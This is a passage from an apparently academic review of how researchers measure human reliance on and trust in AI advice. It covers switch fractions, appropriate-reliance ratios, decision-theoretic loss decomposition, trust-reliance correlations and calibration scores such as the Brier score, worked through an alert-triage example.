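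Researchers can also record how often operators check the AI's work. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each verdict came with two evidence documents that participants could open with a click. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any, though a click doesn't show whether someone read the document. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. The rate may be higher here partly because the documents opened in the same window. Of the participants who saw no written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one, but average trust did not differ detectably between the groups.

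Most of these measures assume that the AI gives one answer, which the operator accepts or rejects. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails for language models. A user may accept a model's argument but not its recommendation, or keep one paragraph of a draft and rewrite the rest. Earlier replies may also shape the user's next question. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the model's text survives in the final version and tracking the model's influence from turn to turn. Surviving text is easy to count but ambiguous, because a user may keep a sentence after checking it carefully or without reading it.

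### Whether the operator answers first

Calculating the switch fraction or the weight of advice requires an answer from the operator before the advice appears. Raees and Papangelis found this sequential design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Four used a concurrent design, in which the case and the advice appear together (some papers used both).

A concurrent design is closer to the way many people work, but it can't show what the operator would have answered alone. In the alert example, 32 of the operator's final answers repeat errors the AI made. A concurrent study would count all 32 as over-reliance, although the operator had made 20 of those errors independently. The sequential design separates those 20 from the 12 that the AI caused.

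Answering first may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, because it makes people think about the case and gives them a position to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation with the question, while others made a prediction first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. The reanalysis found that people who answered first relied on the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing which recommendations to accept. Researchers who ask participants to answer first may therefore underestimate over-reliance in workplaces where advice appears immediately.

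Researchers can learn operators' own answers without asking for them just before the advice. They can have operators judge all the cases alone in one session and again with the AI in another, though operators may remember some cases or improve with practice. Or they can give the cases to a separate group without AI, as in the baseline for the face experiment. This comparison shows how many answers the AI changed on average, but not which ones.

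### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis looked for studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. They found three views of what appropriate reliance means. Ten studies took the traditional view, ten the "appropriateness" view and two the "dominance" view. The table applies all three to the alert example.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Alerts | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
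|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 120 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 30 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
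| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The traditional view considers only the AI's answer and the operator's final answer. The appropriateness view leaves out the 140 alerts on which the operator and the AI agreed from the start, because they don't show whether the operator can tell good advice from bad. The dominance view is concerned with whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. It applies the term "over-reliance" even to the 30 cases in which the operator was right to switch to the AI's answer, which is confusing for readers used to the traditional view.

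The measured rate of over-reliance can depend heavily on how it is defined. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance in their text as accepting incorrect advice. The operator does this on 32 of the AI's 40 errors, or 80%. The formula in their appendix instead divides the number of right answers the operator abandoned after seeing the AI's advice by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 12 out of 60, or 20%. Both figures describe the same operator doing the same work, so readers can't compare over-reliance rates between papers without checking each paper's denominator.

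Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance, where people accept too much from the AI, but only eight reported under-reliance, where they reject too much. Twenty used lay participants or online workers, and about a third simulated the AI. The review therefore gives little evidence about trained operators using a system they know.

### Two ratios of appropriate reliance

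The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, who proposed two ratios in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person is wrong at first and the AI is right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes it as the proportion of these cases in which the person switches to the correct recommendation. Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person is right at first and the AI is wrong, and is the proportion in which the person holds firm:

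relative AI reliance = right switches to the AI / cases where only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right refusals to switch / cases where only the person was right

The operator's relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75, and their relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. They accept most of the AI's corrections but also give up most of their own right answers when the AI contradicts them.

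The two ratios need to be read together, because an operator who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who never switches scores the reverse. Someone who switched at random on 70% of disagreements would average 0.70 and 0.30. Random switching at any rate gives ratios that add up to 1 on average, so a sum above 1 is a sign that the operator can tell good advice from bad. The operator's sum is 1.15, which is only slightly better than chance. They get 38 of the 60 disputed alerts right, and random switching at the same rate would get an average of 34 right.

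The ratios also explain why the operator finishes two right answers below the AI. Refusing to switch saves 8 right answers but loses 10 that the AI would have supplied. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, this framework defines reliance as appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The operator hasn't met that standard. Perfect discrimination, with both ratios at 1, would give 180 right answers, or 90%. It couldn't prevent the remaining 20 errors because both the operator and the AI make them.

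A single score for appropriate reliance can hide differences that the two ratios would show. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined answer and by 3.8 points when it gave its advice in separate parts. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise the overall score.

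The ratios are also imprecise when disagreements are few. The operator judged 200 alerts, but relative self-reliance depends on only 20 of them, and 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 0.64. In a short experiment, a participant may see only one or two such cases, or none. If there are none, the ratio is undefined.

### What misplaced reliance costs

Judging each decision by its outcome can lead to contradictory diagnoses. The operator did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. But 32 of their 42 final errors came from accepting its wrong answers, which suggests they should have followed it less. Guo and colleagues describe this contradiction in published experiments and blame it on definitions that merge two failures: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it on the wrong cases.

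Their framework separates these failures by comparing the real operator with an ideal one who knows the probability that each answer is right. It starts from the reliance level, which is the probability that the operator chooses the AI's answer when the two differ. For the alert operator this is 42/60, or 0.70, the same as the switch fraction. It then uses four scores:

- R₀, the baseline, is the better of always following the AI and always following the human.
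- R, the benchmark, is the best score available to someone who chooses between the two answers case by case.
- Rₘ is the best score available to someone who chooses the AI's answer exactly as often as the real operator does.
- B is the operator's actual score.

The framework divides the operator's shortfall into two losses, each as a share of what an ideal decision-maker could gain over the baseline:

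reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

If an ideal operator could tell which answer was right on every disputed alert, R would be 180 and R₀ 160. This ideal operator would follow the AI on 40 of the 60 disagreements. Someone who had to follow it on 42 would accept two wrong answers, so Rₘ is 178. The real operator's score is 158. The reliance loss is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, and the discrimination loss is 20/20, or 1.00. The real operator follows the AI almost as often as they should, but on the wrong alerts, so telling them to trust it more or less would do little good.

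This benchmark is demanding because few people could recognise every error. Suppose instead that the only clue is whether an alert is routine or unusual, and that the operator alone is right on 70% of each kind. The best policy is then to follow the AI on the 34 disputed routine alerts, where it is right 32 times, and ignore it on the 26 disputed unusual ones, where it is right only 8 times. R falls to 170 and Rₘ to about 167, so the reliance loss is 0.31 and the discrimination loss is 0.89. On this benchmark the operator does rely too much, since the ideal reliance level is 0.57. How much of the loss appears to come from over-reliance therefore depends on what the researcher assumes the operator could have known.

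Guo and colleagues faced the same choice when they reanalysed three earlier experiments. Cases such as hotel reviews are all different, so nobody can observe how often the AI is right on any one of them. Their main analysis treated the right answer to every case as knowable, which sets the benchmark too high. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases and reached the same conclusions.

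Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI's help with multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. They suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to improve results because they led people to over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that participants did rely on the AI more than was ideal, but that this did little to worsen their results. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' judgement. Such a study can't show whether people and AI work well together, because always following the AI is nearly the best policy.

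The framework allows only a choice between the operator's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't cover an operator who settles on a number in between. A high discrimination loss also doesn't show whether the operator misjudged the AI or themselves, and the remedies would differ.

### Do trust ratings predict reliance?

The correlation of 0.425 in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* comes from Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, which the thesis reprints, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. For each claim, participants either used the AI's prediction or chose to do more research. They rated their trust at the end of the experiment. The AI was wrong on half of the claims, and participants used its prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

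A correlation of 0.425 is moderate. If both scores follow bell curves, a person in the top half for trust has about a 64% chance of being in the top half for reliance. With 208 participants, the true correlation plausibly lies between 0.31 and 0.53. Because participants rated their trust last, their reliance may also have influenced their trust.

Warren and colleagues also report an overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and reliance but, without explanation, negative correlations within each of the three explanation groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one only if the groups' averages differ greatly, and these did not. A simple sign error would not explain the inconsistency either, because reversing the signs would give an overall correlation of roughly 0.3. The 0.425 figure fits the regression they report alongside it, so it may well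 be right, but it needs confirming.

People with higher trust scores also more often cited the AI's explanation (correlation 0.26) and less often cited the evidence (−0.29) when describing how they reached their decisions. These correlations are small, but they are in the direction Lee and See's account of trust would predict.

Pearson and colleagues' face experiment offers weaker support for using ratings to predict behaviour. After the task, participants filled in a questionnaire about AI in general, with separate scores for positive views and for misgivings. The researchers calculated two measures from signal detection theory, one for the ability to tell two things apart and one for a general leaning towards one response. They based the second on how often participants' answers matched right and wrong predictions, so it measures readiness to go along with the guidance, although they describe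 it as a leaning towards calling faces real. The published averages confirm this, since matching 76% of right predictions and 43% of wrong ones gives a score of −0.26, close to the reported −0.28.

On this reading, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict how readily people followed the guidance. However, people with fewer misgivings about AI did worse on the first measure, telling real faces from fake ones. This relationship was significant among those who thought their guidance came from an AI but not among those who thought it came from people. A favourable view of AI may have made people less careful with its advice, but the questionnaire measured general attitudes to AI, not trust in this particular system.

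People also reported their own reliance poorly. Those who said they had always used the guidance matched it on only 49.7 of the 80 faces. Those who said they had read it but not used it matched it on 43.5, and ignoring it completely would have produced about 40 matches. A question about trust is unlikely to predict reliance much better, since even a direct question about what people had done minutes earlier predicted it this poorly.

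Studies closer to working conditions are also mixed. Neither Porter and Fealing's picture-sorting experiment nor Ranes and colleagues' study of military aviators found a link between trust and reliance, though the aviator study was so small that it would miss a true correlation of 0.425 more than half the time. The best-known older evidence, from Lee and Moray in 1994, is more encouraging. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant that they could control manually or automatically. They tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their manual control, and manual control when the reverse was true.

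These results suggest that trust ratings have some relationship with how often people follow a system, but not a strong or dependable one. Even a strong relationship would not make trust a measure of appropriate reliance. Suppose that a rise in trust makes the alert operator switch to the AI's answer in 36 of the 40 disagreements where the AI is right, and in 18 of the 20 where it is wrong. Higher trust has predicted greater reliance, but relative self-reliance has dropped from 0.40 to 0.10 and accuracy is still 79%.

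### Why the link may be weak

Lee and Moray's result suggests one reason. An operator who rates their trust in the AI at 5 out of 7 and their own skill at 6 will tend to work alone, while a colleague who rates them at 4 and 2 will tend to use the AI despite trusting it less. A study that measures only trust will find a weak or even negative correlation between trust and reliance, although trust influences both people's choices. An easy remedy is to also ask operators about their self-confidence on the same tasks.

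Workload can also weaken the link between trust and reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people rely on AI for reasons other than trust, such as to save time and effort, to avoid risk or to explore what it can do. An analyst with 20 alerts an hour can follow up her doubts, but with 200 an hour she may have to accept most of the AI's answers whether or not she trusts them. If workload differs between operators, it adds variation in reliance that trust can't explain. If it is very high for everyone, nearly all operators accept nearly everything, which leaves little variation for trust ratings to predict.

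Reliance also depends on the stakes and on how much control the person gives up. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people chose one of three AI advisers, or none, for hypothetical tasks. They rejected all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted and in 38% when it would act on their behalf, although the advisers were the same in both cases. A trust rating collected without specifying what the AI will be allowed to do can't predict both decisions. These were stated preferences, though, and people might delegate differently in practice.

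The remaining reasons are statistical. A correlation between trust and reliance shrinks when the people in a study have similar levels of trust. If the correlation is 0.425 in the general public, and trust varies half as much among analysts who have all used the same AI for a year, the expected correlation among the analysts is about 0.23. Operators who distrusted the system most may have stopped using it or left, which narrows the range of trust further. Experiments that compare a good system with a bad one widen that range, which can inflate the correlation.

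Reliance scores can also be inconsistent. Warren and colleagues' participants made only eight decisions each, so a single misread claim could change a person's reliance score by an eighth of its range. Random error of this kind lowers a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(score consistency of trust × score consistency of reliance)

If trust scores have a consistency of 0.9 and reliance scores only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between trust and reliance will appear as about 0.40. Measuring reliance over four times as many decisions of the same kind would raise the consistency of its scores to 0.8 and the observed correlation to about 0.51. With the original number of decisions, a perfectly consistent trust questionnaire would raise the observed correlation only to 0.42, yet researchers often put more effort into the consistency of their questionnaires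 than of their reliance measures.

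## Comparing trust with how reliable the system is

A rise in an operator's trust can be good or bad, depending on whether they previously trusted the AI too little or too much, so researchers have to compare trust with the system's actual performance. Lee and See plot the operator's trust on the vertical axis against the system's capability on the horizontal axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Above it, the operator overtrusts the system, which may lead to misuse, and below it, the operator distrusts the system, which may lead to disuse.

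In their terms, calibration is how closely trust matches capability, or how close the operator is to the diagonal. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so it is poor if very different levels of capability produce nearly the same trust. Trust has functional specificity if it reflects what particular functions or modes can do, not just the whole system, and temporal specificity if it follows changes in capability from moment to moment, not just the long-run average.

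An operator's trust can be well calibrated but lack functional specificity, or the reverse. Suppose the alert AI is right on 95% of routine alerts, 57.5% of unusual ones and 80% overall. An operator who thinks it is right on 80% of alerts of every kind is perfectly calibrated for the system as a whole, but their trust has no functional specificity. An operator who estimates 75% for routine alerts and 37.5% for unusual ones correctly estimates the difference between the two kinds, but underestimates the AI by 20 percentage points on both.

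### Four assumptions behind "trust should equal reliability"

On the simplest account, an operator's trust is calibrated when it equals the system's reliability and this tells them how much to rely on it. The account needs four assumptions:

1. Trust and reliability share a unit.
2. The system has one true reliability.
3. Trust is only a belief about accuracy.
4. The right level of reliance follows from the system's accuracy alone.

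None of them holds as stated, though researchers have found partial ways around each.

### A shared unit

A trust rating of 5 out of 7 can be converted to 71% by dividing 5 by 7. It can also be converted to 67%, because a seven-point scale usually starts at 1, which makes a 5 four of the six possible steps above the bottom. The ratings provide no basis for choosing between the two conversions, and both assume equal steps between answers.

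The ends of the two scales don't match either. On yes-or-no alerts, an AI that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so an operator might sensibly give it the lowest rating. A rating of 1 would then correspond to 50% accuracy, not 14% or 0%. An AI that was always wrong would be very useful, because the operator could reverse its answers.

The easiest way to compare trust with reliability is to ask operators to estimate the system's accuracy as a percentage. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), 94 students estimated between rounds what percentage of a system's text classifications were accurate. Researchers can subtract the system's actual accuracy from such an estimate. However, this measures perceived reliability, which is narrower than trust.

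Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, proposed measuring trust, reliance and system capability on ratio scales while people play a game with a robot. Ratio scales have a true zero, but two quantities measured on ratio scales don't necessarily share a unit. Length and weight, for example, are both measured on ratio scales but can't be compared with each other, and the same problem can arise with trust and capability. Another approach places perceived and actual ability on one latent scale, which requires a model of how operators form their beliefs.

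### Which reliability

An estimate of 80% for the alert AI's reliability is correct overall, but too low for routine alerts and much too high for unusual ones. Reliability also depends on how it is measured. The fault alarm is right on about 99% of readings, but only about 9% of its alarms are true, because it gives about ten false alarms for every true one.

Operators may respond to one measure of a system's reliability and benefit from another. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) had 122 airport security screeners search simulated X-ray images with the help of an automatic explosives detector. The researchers varied the detector's accuracy, its positive predictive value (the share of its alarms that are true) and its d′, which measures how well it separates dangerous bags from harmless ones. Whether screeners complied with the detector depended on its positive predictive value. But where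 screeners did poorly without help, detectors with a higher d′ brought large benefits. A researcher who asked these screeners how "reliable" the detector was would not know which of the three measures they had in mind.

Researchers can address this by naming the measure and the kind of case, but there is a limit to how finely they can divide the cases. On a single alert the AI is either right or wrong, so its reliability is 100% or 0%, and only an operator who already knew the answer could match their trust to it. The useful groups are those that operators can recognise before they decide. If an operator couldn't tell routine alerts from unusual ones, the overall figure of 80% would be their best estimate for every alert, and it would be unfair to call that estimate overtrust on the unusual ones.

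### More than a belief about accuracy

Trust is an attitude and not just a belief. An analyst might correctly estimate that an AI is 80% accurate and still not trust it because she is suspicious of its maker. Comparing her trust with the AI's accuracy would wrongly count her suspicion as a calibration error.

Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to performance. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, give a system's reputation and human-like appearance as examples, and call the resulting trust unwarranted because neither makes the system more reliable. Participants in *CRiDiT* (2026), a test of software that tracks trust during use, reported that structure, clarity and tone influenced how reliable an output seemed even when its content was correct. Their remarks and questionnaire answers suggest what they noticed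 but don't establish what changed their trust.

However, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, found that lay participants hardly distinguished between their trust in an AI in each case, its trustworthiness and its estimated accuracy. A percentage estimate of accuracy may therefore be a fair substitute for a trust rating in short experiments with an unfamiliar system, though perhaps not among experienced operators.

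Even when an operator's estimate matches the AI's accuracy, the match may be luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter definition, under which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. An operator who says 80% because most software seems to work about that well will say 80% again after the AI gets worse. Researchers can detect this only by changing the system's reliability and checking whether trust changes too. Trust can change with reliability only if operators find out how well the system is doing, and often they don't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to an assistant's accuracy only when they received feedback.

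### From accuracy to reliance

An operator who knows exactly how accurate the AI is on each kind of alert still needs to know their own accuracy to decide whether to follow it. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no alert, one of them must be right, so whoever has more right answers overall is right in most of the disagreements. On the 80 unusual alerts, the AI gets 46 right. An experienced operator who is right on 70% of them gets 56, and would lose ten right answers by always following the AI. A novice who is right on half gets 40, and would gain six. Both may correctly put the AI's accuracy at 57.5%, but when they disagree with it, the experienced operator should usually overrule it and the novice should usually follow it.

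The airport study fits this reasoning, since automation helped screeners only slightly where they did well unaided. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) criticises earlier methods of calibrating trust for ignoring the person's chance of being right, and proposes a method that considers both the person's chance and the system's.

People often misjudge their own accuracy. To find hard questions for the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the researchers gave psychology students 30 two-choice questions. The students were right 47% of the time, slightly below chance, but their average confidence was 64.3%. A student with average accuracy and confidence who knew that an AI was right on 60% of such questions might reasonably, but wrongly, prefer their own answers.

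Overall accuracy also doesn't show where the less accurate party is right and the other is wrong. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), an AI classified 12 of 15 images correctly in a skin-cancer task, while participants' first answers were right only 53% of the time. Participants would therefore have done better by always following the AI than by keeping their first answers. But more than half of them were right on two of the three images that the AI got wrong, so they could have done better than the AI if they had some way of recognising those images.

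Finally, the right choice depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose the AI labels an alert harmless and the operator thinks it is a real problem. Let q be the probability that the AI is right in such a disagreement, M the cost of missing a real problem and F the cost of a needless investigation. Following the AI has an expected cost of (1 − q) × M and overruling it an expected cost of q × F, so the operator should follow the AI only if

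q > M / (M + F)

In the version of the example where the operator alone is right on 70% of each kind of alert, the AI is right on 32 of the 34 routine alerts they disagree about. If it is equally dependable when it labels an alert harmless, q is about 0.94. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the operator should follow the AI. If a missed problem is 20 times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the operator should investigate anyway. The scores in Guo and colleagues' framework can take into account how bad each mistake is.

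Participants in *CRiDiT* similarly accepted incomplete answers on open-ended tasks but were stricter about precise calculations, classifications and sources. A participant could trust the same AI more for brainstorming than for arithmetic without misjudging its accuracy on either.

When operators can recognise a kind of case, researchers can compare the operators' estimates of the AI's accuracy on those cases with its measured accuracy. This comparison does not by itself show how much operators should rely on the AI.

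### Scoring estimates of accuracy

Suppose a researcher asks the operator how often the AI is right, and the operator answers 90% for routine alerts and 80% for unusual ones. Let tₖ be the operator's estimate for cases of kind k, rₖ the AI's actual accuracy on them and wₖ their share of all cases. Three simple scores are

signed gap = sum of wₖ × (tₖ − rₖ)

absolute gap = sum of wₖ × |tₖ − rₖ|

slope = sum of wₖ(rₖ − r̄)(tₖ − t̄) / sum of wₖ(rₖ − r̄)²

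where r̄ and t̄ are the weighted averages of actual and estimated accuracy. The signed gap shows whether the operator overestimates or underestimates the AI on the whole. The absolute gap stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. The slope measures resolution, with 1 meaning that estimates change exactly as much as accuracy does.

The operator's estimate of the AI's accuracy is 5 points too low on routine alerts and 22.5 points too high on unusual ones. Routine alerts make up 60% of the total, so the signed gap is 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 22.5, or +6 points. The absolute gap is 3 + 9, or 12 points. The estimates differ by 10 points between the two kinds of alert and actual accuracy differs by 37.5, so the slope is 10/37.5, or 0.27. The operator trusts the AI slightly too little on routine alerts, where it is more accurate, and far too much on unusual ones. A researcher who saw only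 the signed gap would conclude that the operator trusts the AI slightly too much, because the two errors partly cancel.

If operators give an estimate for every case, researchers can use the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting:

Brier score = average of (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the operator's estimated probability that the AI is right on case i, and oᵢ is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. If the operator gives 0.9 for each routine alert and 0.8 for each unusual one, the squared errors add up to 6.0 for the routine alerts and 23.6 for the unusual ones. The Brier score is then 29.6 / 200, or 0.148. The table compares the operator with three others.

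| Estimates (routine, unusual) | Signed gap | Absolute gap | Slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% (the operator) | +6 | 12 | 0.27 | 0.148 |
| 80%, 80% | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 75%, 37.5% | −20 | 20 | 1 | 0.166 |
| 95%, 57.5% (correct) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.126 |

Who ranks second best depends on the score used. Someone who says 80% for everything has a perfect signed gap, and someone whose estimates are always 20 points too low has a perfect slope. The operator does better than both on the absolute gap and the Brier score. A study that reports only one of these scores can therefore make an intervention look successful when it has only moved operators' estimates up or down.

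Even someone with correct estimates scores 0.126, because the Brier score also contains uncertainty that no estimate for a whole kind of alert could remove. Statisticians split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − separation + uncertainty

The calibration part is the weighted average of (tₖ − rₖ)², which is 0.022 for the operator. Uncertainty depends only on the AI's overall accuracy and is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Separation measures how much the AI's accuracy differs between cases that received different estimates, and is 0.034. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses the calibration part to score its participants.

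Statisticians usually call the separation part "resolution", but it differs from Lee and See's resolution. The separation part is higher when people give different estimates for different kinds of case, however small the difference. An operator who said 81% for routine alerts and 80% for unusual ones would get the full 0.034, and so would one who gave the higher estimate to the wrong kind. The slope would be 0.03 for the first operator and negative for the second.

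It isn't always reasonable to expect a slope of 1. Suppose a newcomer hears that the AI is right 80% of the time and gives this as much weight as seeing ten alerts. They then see 20 routine alerts, of which the AI gets 19 right (95%), and 20 unusual ones, of which it gets 12 right (60%). Combining what they heard with what they saw, they estimate the AI's accuracy at 27/30 (90%) for routine alerts and 20/30 (67%) for unusual ones. The observed rates differ by 35 points and the estimates by 23, which gives a slope of 0.67. The newcomer has reasoned correctly but has seen too few alerts to abandon their starting estimate, and the slope should approach 1 as they see more.

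The AI's measured accuracy is uncertain too. It got 46 of 80 unusual alerts right, so its long-run accuracy on such alerts could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%. The operator's estimate of 80% is clearly too high, but an estimate of 65% could well be correct. In a short experiment, researchers should test the AI on many more cases than participants see.

Some studies compare people's confidence in an AI with the AI's own confidence instead of its accuracy. *What large language models know and what people think they know* defines the calibration gap as the difference between people's confidence in a language model's answers and the model's own confidence. It also defines a discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models distinguish right answers from wrong ones. According to UC Irvine (2025), whose researchers led the work, participants consistently overestimated how reliable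 the answers were, and standard explanations didn't help them judge which answers were likely to be correct.

The model's confidence is a good standard for judging trust only if the model is well calibrated. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), miscalibrated confidence made people's reliance less appropriate, and people had trouble detecting the miscalibration unless the researchers told them about it. An operator whose trust exactly matched a miscalibrated model's confidence would show no calibration gap by this standard but would still be wrong about the model's accuracy.

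### Comparing trust ratings between systems

Most researchers have not used percentage estimates. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 studies, published from 1992 onwards, that tried to calibrate people's trust in automated systems. The most common method was to give people systems of high and low reliability and test whether they rated the more reliable one as more trustworthy. This method avoids the problem of units because it uses only the order of the ratings.

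This method also can't show whether people trust a system too much or too little. Suppose people rate systems that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time at 4.0, 4.4, 4.8 and 5.2 out of 7. The ratings rise with accuracy, but they don't show whether 4.0 is too much trust for a system that is wrong 40% of the time. As Wischnewski and colleagues point out, people could overtrust both systems in a comparison, or undertrust both, and still rank them correctly. In Lee and See's terms, the method tests for some resolution but does not measure calibration.

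In 49 of the 96 papers, each participant experienced only one condition. Such a study can show that people who used the better system trusted it more on average, but not that any one person's trust would have dropped if their system had got worse.

Other studies in the survey correlated trust with reliability and took a larger correlation to mean better calibration. But a correlation measures how consistently two things change together, not how much they change. If an operator's estimates rose in even steps from 80% to 81% while the AI's accuracy rose in even steps from 57.5% to 95%, the correlation would be 1.

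Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, came closer to the definition with a measure they called trust sensitivity. They varied the reliability of an automated aid for baggage screening and measured how much each user's trust changed with it. They also recognized the measure's weakness, which is that a very sensitive user may overreact, dropping a good aid after a brief run of errors, and so make worse decisions about when to rely on it. When trust is measured on a rating scale, researchers can't say how large a change would be an overreaction, because there is no correct number of rating points for trust to change with each percentage point of reliability.

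Eighteen of the papers measured how far people's behaviour departed from an ideal instead of using ratings. In one, by Jensen and colleagues, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and earned credit for speed and accuracy. They could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, and the aid's reliability determined how many images they ought to delegate. Delegating 18 images counted as overtrust, and delegating only 10 counted as undertrust. The standard is clear, but Wischnewski and colleagues note that participants may have delegated more images just to save work. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* criticises researchers for measuring trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way even though they are different concepts.

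Little of the surveyed research comes from real work. None of the 96 papers reported a field study, and only about nine recruited experts. Wischnewski and colleagues had already excluded studies that did not try to match trust with the system's ability, so the literature on trust in general is probably weaker on this point.

### Whether better estimates lead to better decisions

Correcting an operator's estimate of the AI's accuracy changes their decisions only if it moves the estimate past the point where they would act differently. Suppose the operator knows that they are right on 70% of alerts of each kind, and follows the AI wherever they think it is more accurate. If they estimate its accuracy at 80% on unusual alerts and 90% on the rest, they follow it on every alert and get 160 right. Training that lowers the estimate for unusual alerts to 72.5% shrinks the absolute gap from 12 points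 to 9, but the operator still follows the AI on every alert and still gets 160 right. Lowering the estimate further, to 67.5%, shrinks the gap by only 2 more points, to 7, but the operator now uses their own judgement on unusual alerts and gets 170 right.

People can get better at estimating an AI's reliability without doing better work with it. In a September 2026 experiment with 917 participants, "reliability cards" about an AI improved people's estimates, but the experiment did not establish a gain in performance. There may have been no gain, or one too small to detect.

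The kind of information matters as well. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five ways. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had done on earlier cases like the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. One would expect this from the alert example. An operator who knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time has no reason to check some alerts more carefully than others until they learn that it gets only 57.5% of unusual alerts right.

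Participants who made better decisions in that study did not report understanding the AI any better. Gurney and colleagues infer that calibration develops more through exposure than through explanation. The result at least shows that people's reports of understanding a system are a poor measure of how well they use it.

### Explanations, probabilities and the AI's mistakes

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people recognise an AI's mistakes. In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but did not raise their confidence, which was 3.66 out of 5 before and 3.61 after. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 without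 improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

The researchers told these students, through the interface, that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. This was a rough average for two systems, a specialised puzzle-solver that had scored 87.9% and a language model that had scored 62.5%, so it was accurate for neither. When a student's first answer differed from the AI's, the student needed to know how often the AI was right in such cases. The published percentages imply that it was right on 108 of those 206 puzzles, or 52%. A student who applied the 76% figure to disagreements would have trusted the AI too much because of what the researchers had told them.

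On those puzzles, students who were more confident at first were less likely to switch to the AI's answer. They switched 81.8% of the time at the lowest level of confidence and 35.9% at the highest. Cohen and colleagues rightly do not call this good calibration, since whether a student should keep their first answer depends on whether the AI is right.

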